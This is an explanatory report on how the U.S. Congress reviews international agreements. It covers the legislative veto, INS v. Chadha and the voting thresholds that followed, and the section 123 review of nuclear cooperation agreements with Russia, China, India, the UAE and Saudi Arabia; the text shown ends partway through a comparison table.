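The advantage has limits. Models by the political scientist Helen Milner suggest that when one side has better information, greater distance between president and legislature does not always get the president a better deal. Ahmer Tarar, who studied negotiations in which both sides are constrained, found that poor information can eliminate the advantage. A president who seems unable to deliver any agreement will also have trouble finding anyone to negotiate with.

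The USMCA partly fits Schelling's account. Mexico accepted factory-level labor enforcement, which was missing from the text it had signed a year earlier, mainly because the House would not otherwise approve the agreement. But House Democrats also made American negotiators give up the drug rule, which they had already won. The prospect of a later vote strengthens negotiators only on points where Congress wants more than the president does.

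### What the choice of form tells other countries

Yoo argues that the United States benefits from having both Article II treaties and statutes, because each sends other countries a different signal. Getting the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, and officials have to explain the agreement at public hearings. A foreign government that sees this can be more confident that the president meant what he said in the talks. A statute takes somewhat less effort, so it sends a weaker signal at that stage.

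Yoo thinks an agreement approved by statute is easier to enter than a treaty but harder to leave. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. To leave an agreement approved by statute, in Yoo's view, a president would need Congress to pass another statute.

He uses this to explain why the United States tends to make arms control agreements as treaties and trade agreements as statutes. Military capabilities are secret, so rivals need convincing information about them, but each also wants to be able to leave the agreement if its security changes. In trade, much of the relevant information is already public, and companies deciding whether to build factories care more about whether low tariffs will last.

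There is little direct evidence for this theory. Hathaway knew of one empirical study, by Lisa Martin, which found that treaties were the costlier signal, but it did not separate agreements approved by Congress from those the president had made alone. A simpler, historical explanation for the pattern Yoo describes is that Congress developed the statutory route largely for trade, while the Senate kept its traditional role elsewhere.

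Yoo's argument also depends on a disputed claim about withdrawal. Hathaway believes that a president can leave either kind of agreement alone unless Congress expressly restricted withdrawal when it approved the agreement, though she thinks the case for congressional control is much stronger for statutes. Leynov argues in *Unilateral Executive Withdrawal from Congressional-Executive Agreements* that only the president can tell other governments that the United States is leaving, but that the president generally cannot repeal the statute that carried out the agreement. If so, the United States could end its commitment to a partner while some of the American legislation stayed in force.

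A president can also undermine an agreement without withdrawing from it, as Trump did when he applied his emergency tariffs to countries whose trade agreements Congress had approved. A country that wants a firmer commitment could ask Congress to limit withdrawal in the approving law, but Leynov doubts that Congress can take away the president's power to announce a withdrawal.

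## Why does Congress now need two-thirds of both chambers to block an agreement?

Thirty-four senators are enough to defeat an Article II treaty, but under most review-and-disapproval schemes, the same number can save an agreement that every other member of Congress wants to stop. For half a century, Congress attached legislative vetoes to the powers it delegated, so that a simple majority could cancel what the president did. After the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress kept most of the delegations but settled for a much weaker check.

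### The bargain behind the legislative veto

Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, traces the legislative veto to President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to reorganize the executive branch without having to get each change through Congress. In 1929 he proposed that Congress let him make the changes and keep the power to revise them within a limited time. Congress agreed in 1932. Hoover's orders would take effect after 60 days unless either chamber passed a resolution against them, so opponents could no longer stall or amend his plans and had to vote them down. Hoover lost the election that November, and the House rejected all of his proposals in January.

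Franklin Roosevelt later asked for the same power, but under his plan Congress could reject a reorganization only by joint resolution, which he could veto. Most review schemes now work this way. The Senate agreed in 1938, but the House balked because its members saw that they would be giving power away by a simple majority and could recover it only with two-thirds of both chambers. Within days Roosevelt accepted a concurrent resolution instead, and the law passed in 1939.

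The same bargain soon spread to foreign affairs. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941 let Roosevelt send military supplies to American allies, and let Congress end that power by concurrent resolution. He privately considered this provision unconstitutional but signed the law because of the emergency. His attorney general published the objection only in 1953. Congress went on to attach legislative vetoes to nuclear cooperation agreements in 1958, foreign aid in 1961 and arms sales in the 1970s. By 1975, according to one count, 196 statutes contained 295 such procedures. Eleven presidents, from Woodrow Wilson to Ronald Reagan, objected to legislative vetoes but kept signing laws that contained them, because Congress would not otherwise have delegated so much power.

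Congress seldom used these vetoes. Hathaway cites a count of 125 between 1932 and 1984, only 35 of them against an agency's regulation, project or decision. She argues that the small number is a poor measure of their influence, because officials who expected a veto would change a proposal before submitting it, as presidents did with some arms sales. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, since negotiators often leave no record of deals they decided not to propose.

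### What the Supreme Court decided

An immigration case ended the bargain. Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he met the legal requirements, including good character and the prospect of extreme hardship if deported. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions. In December 1975, days before its deadline, the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, and they passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

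Chadha challenged the deportation order. The Immigration and Naturalization Service agreed with him that the veto was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate had to defend the veto in court. In the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven justices sided with Chadha, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of them.

Burger reasoned that the House had made law, because its vote overruled the attorney general and changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only if both chambers pass the measure (bicameralism) and then send it to the president to sign or veto (presentment).

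The Constitution makes a few explicit exceptions, such as the Senate's power over treaties, but the legislative veto is not one of them. Congress had chosen to let the attorney general decide these cases, and it was bound by that choice until it changed the law.

The veto in Chadha's case could be used by a single chamber. Two weeks later, the Court also rejected a veto that required both chambers, in a law on the Federal Trade Commission. The Court gave no opinion, but its decision left little doubt that Congress could no longer use concurrent resolutions to block agreements under the nuclear and arms sales laws.

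Justice Byron White wrote the main dissent. He warned that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other provisions and left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between trying to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance and leaving major policy to officials it could not effectively check. He also thought the majority had misunderstood how the veto worked. Chadha was already deportable, and his status could change permanently only if the attorney general, the House and the Senate all accepted the change. A bill granting him residence would have needed the same agreement among the president and both chambers.

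White's argument applies fairly well to international agreements. If an agreement cannot take effect until a review period ends, a vote against it leaves things as they were. The majority answered that Congress cannot turn executive proposals into law by staying silent. Justice Lewis Powell would have ruled more narrowly, because the House had acted like a court by judging six individuals. If his view had prevailed, vetoes over international agreements might well have survived.

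### Why the delegations stayed

The Court struck out the House's veto but left the attorney general's power in place. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress would never have granted the power without the veto. The dispute was over severability, which is whether the rest of a law can stand after a court removes the unconstitutional part. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that courts have usually let the rest stand, so officials kept their powers without the veto. In at least one important exception, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the president's power to delay spending could not survive without the veto Congress had attached to it.

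Congress often responded by just replacing the concurrent resolution in a law with a joint resolution, although many experts had expected it to restrict the president more tightly. It did this for a provision on import relief in 1984, for nuclear cooperation agreements and national emergencies in 1985, and for arms agreements in 1986. Forty years after the change to the emergencies law, President Trump declared national emergencies as the basis for his tariffs. Because of that change, Congress could end the emergencies only with a measure that he could veto.

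Congress could have set a tougher rule by requiring a joint resolution of approval, as it did when it rewrote the law on executive reorganization in 1984. Under that law, a reorganization plan would fail if either chamber did nothing. Fisher reports that the Reagan administration found this requirement so burdensome that it didn't ask Congress to renew the reorganization power after it expired.

Hathaway suggests several reasons why Congress did not do the same for international agreements. Members had rarely used their vetoes, and changing "concurrent" to "joint" probably looked like a technical correction. A separate vote on every agreement was impractical. Members who cared about international cooperation had reason to fear that requiring such votes would halt it, while the others were happy to leave the work to the president. These are inferences, because the changes attracted little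 attention at the time and members said little about their motives.

She also argues that a joint resolution of disapproval gives Congress nothing new, since it can always pass an ordinary law against an agreement. Both require the same number of votes, but a review law can also delay the agreement and include expedited procedures to force a vote. The delay is valuable because it lets Congress act before the United States makes a promise, whereas a law passed later may force the country to break one.

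Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes since the *Chadha* decision. According to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, it enacted nearly 1,000 between the decision and the end of 2013. Fisher found that most of those passed by 1992 required agencies to get approval from particular committees. Agencies often comply, though no court would make them, because they will need money from Congress the following year. A president who has staked his reputation on a major policy has less reason to give way. In June 2026 the Senate voted 50–48 to adopt a House-passed resolution against Trump's war with Iran. The measure was symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance," according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

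### Counting the votes

The House has 435 members and the Senate has 100. If all of them vote, an Article II treaty needs 67 senators. Ex post approval needs 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 60 senators if opponents can filibuster. (The vice president can break a tie in the Senate, so 50 senators are sometimes enough.)

Before 1983, opponents of an agreement could block it under a two-chamber legislative veto with 218 representatives and 51 senators. They still need those majorities to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can now veto it. To override the veto, they need 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president can therefore keep the agreement in place with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. His own party almost always has that many seats in at least one chamber.

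If the review law has no expedited procedures, 41 senators can filibuster a disapproval resolution. A filibuster takes more senators than sustaining a veto, but it spares the president from issuing one.

Absences lower the number of votes needed for two-thirds, because the Constitution counts only the members who take part in the vote. Regardless of attendance, just over a third of the voting senators can block a treaty, while just over a third of the voting members in either chamber can keep an agreement from being blocked.

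Congress also needs two-thirds of both chambers to withdraw an advance authorization over the president's objection, since the president can veto the repeal. Stopping a determined president therefore takes as many votes under a review scheme as under a plain authorization.

### How far the president can go

These thresholds also influence what the president negotiates. Suppose we rank possible agreements from 0, which commits the United States to nothing, to 100, which commits it to a great deal. Each member of Congress has a limit, the most far-reaching agreement he or she would prefer to no agreement. Suppose the 100 senators' limits are spread evenly, with one senator's at 1, the next at 2, and so on up to 100, and House members' limits are spread evenly over the same range. The median member's limit in each chamber is then about 50.

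A president who wants the strongest possible commitment needs to satisfy only the pivotal legislator, the member whose vote decides whether the agreement survives. For a treaty, this is the 67th most willing senator, whose limit is 34. If the president negotiates an agreement at 35, he loses that senator and the treaty fails. If he only has to sustain a veto, the pivotal legislator is the 34th most willing senator, whose limit is 67.

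| Rule | Fewest supporters the agreement needs | Furthest the president can go |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators | 34 |
| Ex post approval with a possible filibuster | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 41 |
| Ex post approval without a filibuster | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 50 |
| Two-chamber legislative veto, before 1983 | 218 representatives or 50 senators | 51 |
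| Joint resolution of disapproval | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 67 |

*Chadha* thus moved the president's limit from about the median member's position to 17 points beyond it. For a treaty, the limit is 16 points short of the median.

The gap grows when the chambers disagree. Suppose every representative's limit were 20 points lower, perhaps because the other party had won the House. Under ex post approval, the president could go only to about 30, because both chambers must approve. Under a joint resolution of disapproval, he could still go to 67, because 34 senators alone could protect the agreement.

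Real bargaining is more complicated than this. The extra room helps only a president who wants to go further than the median member would, and the other government has to agree to the terms. Some members who dislike an agreement will still refuse to override a president of their own party, which gives him even more room than the table shows. Others may accept the agreement but vote against it because they know a veto will save it.

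### What a disapproval vote can still achieve

Defenders of review schemes can reply that Congress often influences a president without defeating him. The Congressional Research Service notes that he may decide not to use his veto if opposition is strong enough, and that opponents will sometimes have the votes to override it. Even a vote with no legal effect puts every member's position on record and lets the foreign government see how much support the agreement has. If majorities of both chambers voted against it, that government has good reason to wonder whether the agreement will outlast the president who signed it.

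A waiting period can also help Congress by giving members time to question officials, ask for changes and find allies. One statute sets a 30-day wait and extends it if Congress passes a disapproval resolution, first while the president considers a veto and then while Congress considers an override. The Supreme Court has approved fixed waiting periods, but it hasn't decided whether Congress can lengthen one by its own votes.

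An administration may also offer assurances or change terms to avoid an embarrassing vote. The loss of the legislative veto probably hurt Congress most by reducing this pressure. Hathaway argues that once Congress was less likely to stop an agreement, officials had less reason to consult it beforehand. A president may still want to avoid a public fight, particularly if he will soon need Congress to fund the agreement, but members can no longer threaten to block it with a simple majority.

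Congress can recover some of that leverage by putting an expiration date on the president's authority. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison responded to concerns that a president could veto the repeal of a law. He expected that in doubtful cases Congress would limit how long laws lasted, so that they would need "renewal instead of repeal." A president who wanted to keep making agreements would then need majorities in both chambers to pass a new law, although the old law's expiration alone would not cancel agreements he had already made.

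## How does Congress review a nuclear cooperation agreement under section 123?

American companies may not ship a nuclear reactor or its fuel abroad until the United States has a cooperation agreement with the receiving country and Congress has had time to object to it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists what the agreement must contain and who must review it, while section 130 sets the procedures for a vote. The agreement allows nuclear trade but does not guarantee any particular sale.

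### Before the agreement reaches Congress

The secretary of state negotiates the agreement with technical help from the secretary of energy, who has to agree to the result. They send it to the president with the views of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports. In a letter about the Russia agreement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) concluded that the text, as the two secretaries represented it, had the provisions the law requires. Since 2008 the president has had to keep the House and Senate foreign affairs committees informed during negotiations.

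The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets out nine criteria for these agreements. In simplified form, they are:

1. Safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts material to weapons, stay on everything the United States supplies for as long as the partner controls it, even if the agreement ends.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those without American supplies.
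3. The partner does not use the supplies for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its supplies back if the partner sets off a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The partner does not pass the supplies on without American consent.
6. The partner keeps nuclear material physically secure.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval.
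8. The partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in facilities the United States has approved in advance.
9. The same conditions cover whatever the partner builds or produces with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

Recognized nuclear-weapon states such as Russia do not have to accept safeguards on all their activities or the American right to take supplies back. No country has to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, because the American veto covers only material and facilities connected to American supplies. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would make giving up both a tenth criterion, which only a federal statute could waive.

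The State Department then writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which compares the agreement's text with each criterion and judges whether the controls are good enough to prevent military use. Congress receives the statement with a classified annex. The department is in effect assessing its own work. In 2008, some members of Congress complained that the statement on Russia left out information about Russian nuclear trade with Iran. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, recommended clearer procedures and more time for the intelligence agencies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review such statements. Horner's *U.S.-Russian Civil Nuclear Pact Resubmitted* reports that the GAO's public report did not address the questions about Iran, which investigators answered in classified briefings.

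A 2019 law bars the president from sending Congress this statement if the partner has not adopted an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors broader access. The bar does not apply to countries that already had an agreement in June 2019. For any other country, the president can lift it by explaining the agreement's security benefits to four committees and waiting 90 days.

Finally, the president has to determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it.

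### Ninety days and a vote

The president consults the two foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days of continuous session, and the agreement then lies before Congress for another 60. Both committees are supposed to hold hearings during the second period and recommend approval or disapproval. (Agreements limited to small research reactors need only 30 days before the committees, which can waive the wait.)

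The order of these steps suggests that the president should listen to the committees before deciding. In practice, presidents send everything at once, including the signed determination. Bush (2008), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Russia-United States Agreement on Cooperation*, said that a single submission started the 30-day period and that the 60-day period would follow automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* says that this may defeat the purpose of the consultation.

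On the first day of the 60-day period, leaders in each chamber have to introduce a joint resolution on the agreement, whether or not they support it. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, the resolution automatically leaves the committee. Any senator can then move to take up the resolution, and that motion cannot be debated. Senators may not amend the resolution and may debate it for at most ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster.

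These rules have two weaknesses in the House. First, the House normally counts the 45 days as legislative days, which are roughly the days on which it meets. At five meetings a week, that takes nine weeks, and by then the 60-day period is over. Second, section 130 lets the House Rules Committee decide whether to propose limits on debate and a path to the floor, so opponents in the House have no guaranteed vote.

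The Congressional Research Service thinks the Senate would automatically discharge only one resolution per agreement from committee. If so, an approval resolution introduced at the start of the review can keep a disapproval resolution from reaching the floor. Leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee introduced approval resolutions on the Russia agreement in both 2008 and 2010, though enacting one would not have made the agreement take effect any sooner.

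### The two tracks

An agreement that meets all nine criteria can take effect after the 60 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president exempts an agreement from a criterion, Congress must approve it by joint resolution. The president can grant an exemption if he finds that insisting on the criterion would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or otherwise endanger security. Kerr and Nikitin write that Congress must approve an exempted agreement by the end of the 60 days, but the clause requiring approval includes no deadline.

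The default rule therefore depends on what the agreement contains. Suppose a country refuses to let the United States block reprocessing. If American negotiators persuade it to give way, 34 senators can protect the agreement by sustaining the president's veto of a resolution of disapproval. If they drop the demand, majorities in both chambers must approve the agreement. Both governments thus have a reason to accept all nine criteria, and American negotiators can point out that leaving one out would require a vote of approval in Congress.

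The executive branch decides which track applies, which is the weak point in the process. The State Department assesses whether the text meets the criteria, and the president decides whether it needs an exemption. If members of Congress think he has read a criterion too generously, section 123 gives them no separate way to move the agreement to the approval track, so they would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval or some other law. Every agreement now in force counts as nonexempt, though Congress dealt with exemptions for India in a separate statute.

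Congress created the two tracks in July 1985, as part of its response to *INS v. Chadha*:

| Type of agreement | Before the 1985 amendments | Since the 1985 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all the criteria | Takes effect unless both chambers pass a concurrent resolution against it | Takes effect unless a joint resolution of disapproval becomes law |
| Exempted from a criterion | Takes effect unless both chambers pass a concurrent resolution against it | Takes effect only if a joint resolution of approval becomes law |

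Most of the criteria date from 1978. Until 1985, an agreement that the president had exempted from one of them could still take effect if Congress did nothing. Amendments that year made it much harder for Congress to stop an ordinary agreement and for the president to conclude an exempted one. They also added the 30 days of consultation and required the assessment statement to compare the text with each criterion.

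Congress did not update the whole act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation* still contains several concurrent resolutions on exports and on storing foreign nuclear waste.

### Counting the days: the Russia agreement

Every calendar day, including weekends, counts as a day of continuous session unless either chamber is in recess for more than three days. President George W. Bush submitted the agreement with Russia on May 13, 2008, and the count began the next day.

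| Dates in 2008 | What Congress was doing | Days counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14–22 | In session | 9 | 9 |
| May 23–June 2 | House in recess | 0 | 9 |
| June 3–26 | In session | 24 | 33 |
| June 27–July 7 | House in recess, Senate for part of the time | 0 | 33 |
| July 8–August 1 | In session | 25 | 58 |
| August 2–September 7 | House in recess | 0 | 58 |
| September 8 | Both chambers return | 1 | 59 |

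The 30 days of consultation ended on June 23. By September 8, 118 calendar days had passed, but only half of them counted.

In August, the Senate held pro forma sessions, brief meetings at which it does no business, so it never recessed for more than three days. The count still stopped because the House was away. If the House had also held pro forma sessions, the 90th day could have come on September 2, before either chamber returned to work. The rule on recesses is meant to prevent agreements from taking effect in Congress's absence, but pro forma sessions in both chambers can defeat that purpose.

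Even officials found the counting of review days confusing. John Rood, the State Department official who testified on the agreement, described separate counts for the House and Senate, each including only the days that chamber met. But the Congressional Research Service concluded that the law provides for a single count, which pauses when either chamber takes a long recess.

The next problem was the end of the two-year Congress, because a final adjournment (*sine die*, or "without a day") breaks the continuity of the session, and the count has to start again in the new Congress. House leaders planned to adjourn on September 26, which would have been day 77. Day 90 would have fallen on October 9 if both chambers had stayed in session, or on November 24 if they had taken a break for the election and returned on November 12.

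The act does not say whether a new Congress has to repeat all 90 days or only the last 60. Rood thought it had to repeat all 90, and the Congressional Research Service found signs that both chambers would agree with him. New members may not want to rely on consultations held with their predecessors.

Opponents have less time than these dates suggest, because a disapproval must become law before the period ends. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If Congress sends it to him too late, he can wait until the agreement takes effect. Congress therefore needs to finish with at least 11 days left, and realistically more if it hopes to override a veto. In 2008, the House committee might have kept control of the disapproval resolution until October 14, five days after the earliest date the 90 days could have ended.

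### Withdrawal and return

Russia went to war with Georgia in August 2008. On September 8, the day Congress returned, Bush (2008) declared in *Message to the Congress on the Proposed Russia-United States Agreement on Cooperation* that his security determination was "no longer effective". Without that determination, the agreement no longer met the requirements of section 123. No president had withdrawn a 123 agreement before, and the act has no procedure for withdrawing one, but Congress treated the review as over.

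The withdrawal punished Russia but may also have saved the agreement. A senior American official told Reuters, in a report published by RFE/RL, that the Senate would probably have rejected the agreement in protest, making it hard for the next president to revive. A Russian nuclear official gave a similar account, citing a letter from the White House. It is unclear whether opponents had the votes, because they would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Bush. He lost little by withdrawing the agreement, since Congress's planned adjournment would have stopped it from taking effect that year.

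President Obama resubmitted the same text on May 10, 2010, with a new determination and assessment statement. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement* (2010), Obama argued that Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran. The 90-day count started over. Horner reports that some observers said the administration chose the date partly so that the 90 days could end before the new Congress arrived.

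The review of the U.S.-Russian agreement in 2010 nearly ran out of time. It required 90 days of continuous session, and by early November only 75 had counted. Rojansky (2010), in *Lots of Russia Items on U.S. Congress Agenda*, expected the House to meet for just a few days after the election, which would have forced Obama to start over in January. But Congress stayed long enough, and the review ended on December 8, after 212 calendar days, without a disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2011) records that the agreement entered into force on January 11, 2011, after the two governments exchanged notes.

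### What the review leaves out

Once an agreement is in force, agencies make most later decisions. Each export needs a license or other authorization, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licenses without sending them to Congress. If the commission finds that an export fails the legal criteria, the president can overrule it by executive order. The order goes to Congress for 60 days, but the act provides only for a concurrent resolution against it. To be sure of stopping the export, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution or a bill, which the president could veto.

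The Energy Department handles what the act calls subsequent arrangements, which cover matters such as storing spent fuel or giving the American consent that reprocessing requires. It publishes a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, then usually waits 15 days. For reprocessing, it must also report to the two foreign affairs committees and wait 15 days of continuous session, or 15 calendar days in an emergency. In 1988 the department used such an arrangement to give Japan 30 years' advance consent to bring plutonium home from Europe by sea. Congress normally gets notice of these decisions, without any special procedure for voting on them. (It wrote a stricter rule for reprocessing in India.)

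American companies can share reactor designs or train foreign operators without a 123 agreement if the energy secretary authorizes it and the State Department agrees.

Amendments to an agreement almost certainly have to return to Congress, although section 123's review provisions mention only a "proposed agreement". Notes in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* show that Congress also applied its 1974 changes in the review process to amendments, and a related section of the Code treats the nine criteria as requirements for "new and amended agreements". In 2014 Congress passed a special law, overriding section 123, to let the president extend the agreement with South Korea for two years. The law would hardly have been needed if the president could have extended the agreement without review. Reviewing amendments gives Congress a role in some important decisions. Under the Russia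 agreement, for example, the United States could transfer sensitive nuclear technology only after an amendment.

A renewal can more easily avoid congressional review, because negotiators can write it into the original agreement. The agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, completed its first 30 years in April 2026 and renews automatically every five years. Japan's continues until one side ends it, and Taiwan's has no end date. The agreements with Kazakhstan and Ukraine expire in 2029 and have no renewal terms, so continuing them would require new agreements and the full 90 days of congressional review. Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy to Support* (2025) explains that a recent defense law directs the secretary of state to renew or renegotiate agreements that expire within ten years. If the new agreements renew automatically,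 Congress may not review them again for decades.

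## Has congressional review changed nuclear cooperation agreements?

Congress appears never to have blocked a nuclear cooperation agreement by enacting a resolution of disapproval. It probably came closest in 2008, when President Bush withdrew the agreement with Russia before either chamber voted. But Congress can also influence agreements in other ways. It can attach conditions by ordinary law, and a president who expects opposition may demand more from the other country or postpone an agreement. Expected opposition in Congress helped delay an agreement with Saudi Arabia for more than a decade, until the Trump administration dropped the main American conditions in 2025.

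### China: almost 13 years before the first exports

President Reagan submitted the first nuclear agreement with China on July 24, 1985, the same month that Congress rewrote section 123. He had not exempted the agreement from any of section 123's nine criteria, so it could take effect without a vote. Members of Congress disliked parts of the text, including an article that obliged the United States to consider "favorably" Chinese requests to reprocess American-supplied fuel. It was unclear whether the United States could still refuse such requests.

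Congress responded with a joint resolution that favored the agreement but held up the trade. Under *Public Law 99-183* (1985), nuclear exports to China could not begin until the president had certified three things:

- The planned visits and exchanges of information would be effective in ensuring that China used American supplies only for peaceful purposes.
- China had provided more information about its nonproliferation policies and was not violating a section of the Atomic Energy Act that can rule out exports.
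- The promise to consider requests favorably left the United States free to refuse them.

The president also had to report on China's nonproliferation record, and Congress got another 30 days of continuous session after the certification.

Reagan signed the resolution that December. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), he pointed out that he had not needed a law to bring the agreement into force. He thanked members of Congress for finding a text that both sides could accept, and noted that under it only he would decide whether China met the conditions.

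No president made the certifications until January 1998, when Clinton reported them to Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998). The extra review ended that March. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, almost 13 years had passed since Reagan submitted the agreement.

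The 1985 conditions explain only part of the delay. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown in June 1989, Congress passed a separate law that suspended nuclear cooperation with China and required a further certification. But by the time of the crackdown, three and a half years had passed without a president certifying that China met the 1985 conditions.

Meanwhile, China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards, tightened its export rules in 1997, and agreed to cancel the transfer of a uranium conversion plant to Iran. China had something to gain from these steps because the certification was a possible centerpiece for a US-China summit in 1997. It also had other reasons to take them, and nobody can say how much the 1985 law contributed. This episode is still the best evidence that Congress's involvement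 in these agreements can affect what another country does. But the text of the agreement never changed, and the law passed without a fight because Reagan was willing to sign it.

Congress did much less about the replacement agreement that President Obama submitted in April 2015. The agreement gave China advance consent to enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20 percent and, subject to further arrangements, to reprocess spent fuel. Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the Senate might want to add conditions, but Congress enacted none. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement in mid-July. The resolution left the committee automatically, but the Senate did not act on it before the review ended on July 31.

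### India: a vote the president needed

India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. An agreement with India therefore could not meet all nine criteria, and under the usual rules Congress would have to approve it. The Federation of American Scientists argued that Bush would much rather have approval by default, because his allies in Congress could then stall to prevent a vote.

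The U.S. House rulebook notes that the Hyde Act of 2006 allowed the president to exempt certain agreements with India. Congress still voted on the finished agreement, and Bush signed the law approving it on October 8, 2008. Because Bush needed the bill, Congress was able to use it to amend section 123 as well. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the law is the source of the president's duty to keep the two foreign affairs committees informed about nuclear negotiations.

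The nuclear cooperation agreement with India needed a vote in Congress, but it was no slower than the agreement with Russia, which didn't need a vote. President George W. Bush withdrew the Russia agreement a month before he signed the law approving the India agreement.

However, Congress used its vote to approve a large exception to its own rules for India. The Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group, reports that critics faulted the Hyde Act for undermining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It adds that no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, although the Bush administration had promoted the deal partly as a way to increase such sales. A required vote gives members bargaining power, but they may not use it to get stricter terms.

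### The Emirates set a standard

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed that the United States could end nuclear cooperation if the Emirates enriched uranium or reprocessed spent fuel on its territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). American law did not require this condition. Congress's influence on it is hard to judge, since the Emirates may have had its own reasons to give up technologies that can also produce material for bombs. But many members of Congress later called the arrangement the "gold standard" and wanted Saudi Arabia to accept it. They often use the term to include the Additional Protocol.

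The Emirati negotiators also obtained a commitment, in an accompanying document, that the Emirates' terms will be no less favorable than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If another country in the region gets better terms, the Emirates can require the United States to consult about amending the agreement to match.

### Why a Saudi agreement took so long

In 2008, Saudi Arabia said in a nonbinding memorandum that it intended to buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making its own. By 2019, its energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said publicly that if Iran got a nuclear weapon, Saudi Arabia would get one too.

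The Obama administration and the first Trump administration both sought a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the talks had made little progress because the two countries disagreed about the Additional Protocol, enrichment and reprocessing. The dispute reportedly continued under President Biden.

Congress supported the American position. Members introduced bills to require an approval vote on any Saudi agreement, though none became law. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress limited the Export-Import Bank's use of certain funds for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom met nonproliferation conditions. As a senator, Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey to require the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

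The Arms Control Association attributes the long deadlock over the Saudi agreement partly to opposition in both parties. If that is right, Congress's largest effect on the agreement may have been to delay it. But Congress's effect is hard to separate from the views of the administrations, which also wanted the stricter terms.

### The Additional Protocol condition

Under standard safeguards, the IAEA inspects places that hold nuclear material. After secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea exposed the gaps in this system, the agency developed the Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors investigate signs of undeclared work and visit sites that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories. By 2025, 144 countries had adopted an Additional Protocol, but Saudi Arabia had not.

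Section 1264 of the defense act for fiscal year 2020, passed in 2019, makes the protocol a condition for new partners. The president can go ahead without it if he first sends Congress a report defending the agreement. Trump sent one around November 24, 2025, about a week after announcing a framework for nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia.

The Arms Control Association obtained the report and discussed it the following February in *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). The administration argued that American involvement would make the Saudi program more transparent and keep rival suppliers from gaining influence. It proposed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol but gave no details of the agreement. Congress could reject the report only by passing a new law.

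Because of the condition, outsiders knew six months before Trump submitted the agreement that it lacked the Additional Protocol and probably allowed enrichment. Apart from that, the condition only required the president to submit a report and wait 90 days if he dropped the protocol.

### What the two governments signed

Trump approved the 30-year agreement with Saudi Arabia on July 16, 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on July 20, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on July 22. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised exports, jobs and "the highest standards" of nuclear safety and nonproliferation.

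The agreement meets the nine criteria in the administration's view, so it needs no approval vote. The criteria are looser than the gold standard:

| Issue | Section 123 criteria | Emirati agreement, 2009 | Saudi agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | American approval for material connected to American supplies | United States may end cooperation if the Emirates enriches | Possible if both governments agree in writing after a two-year study |
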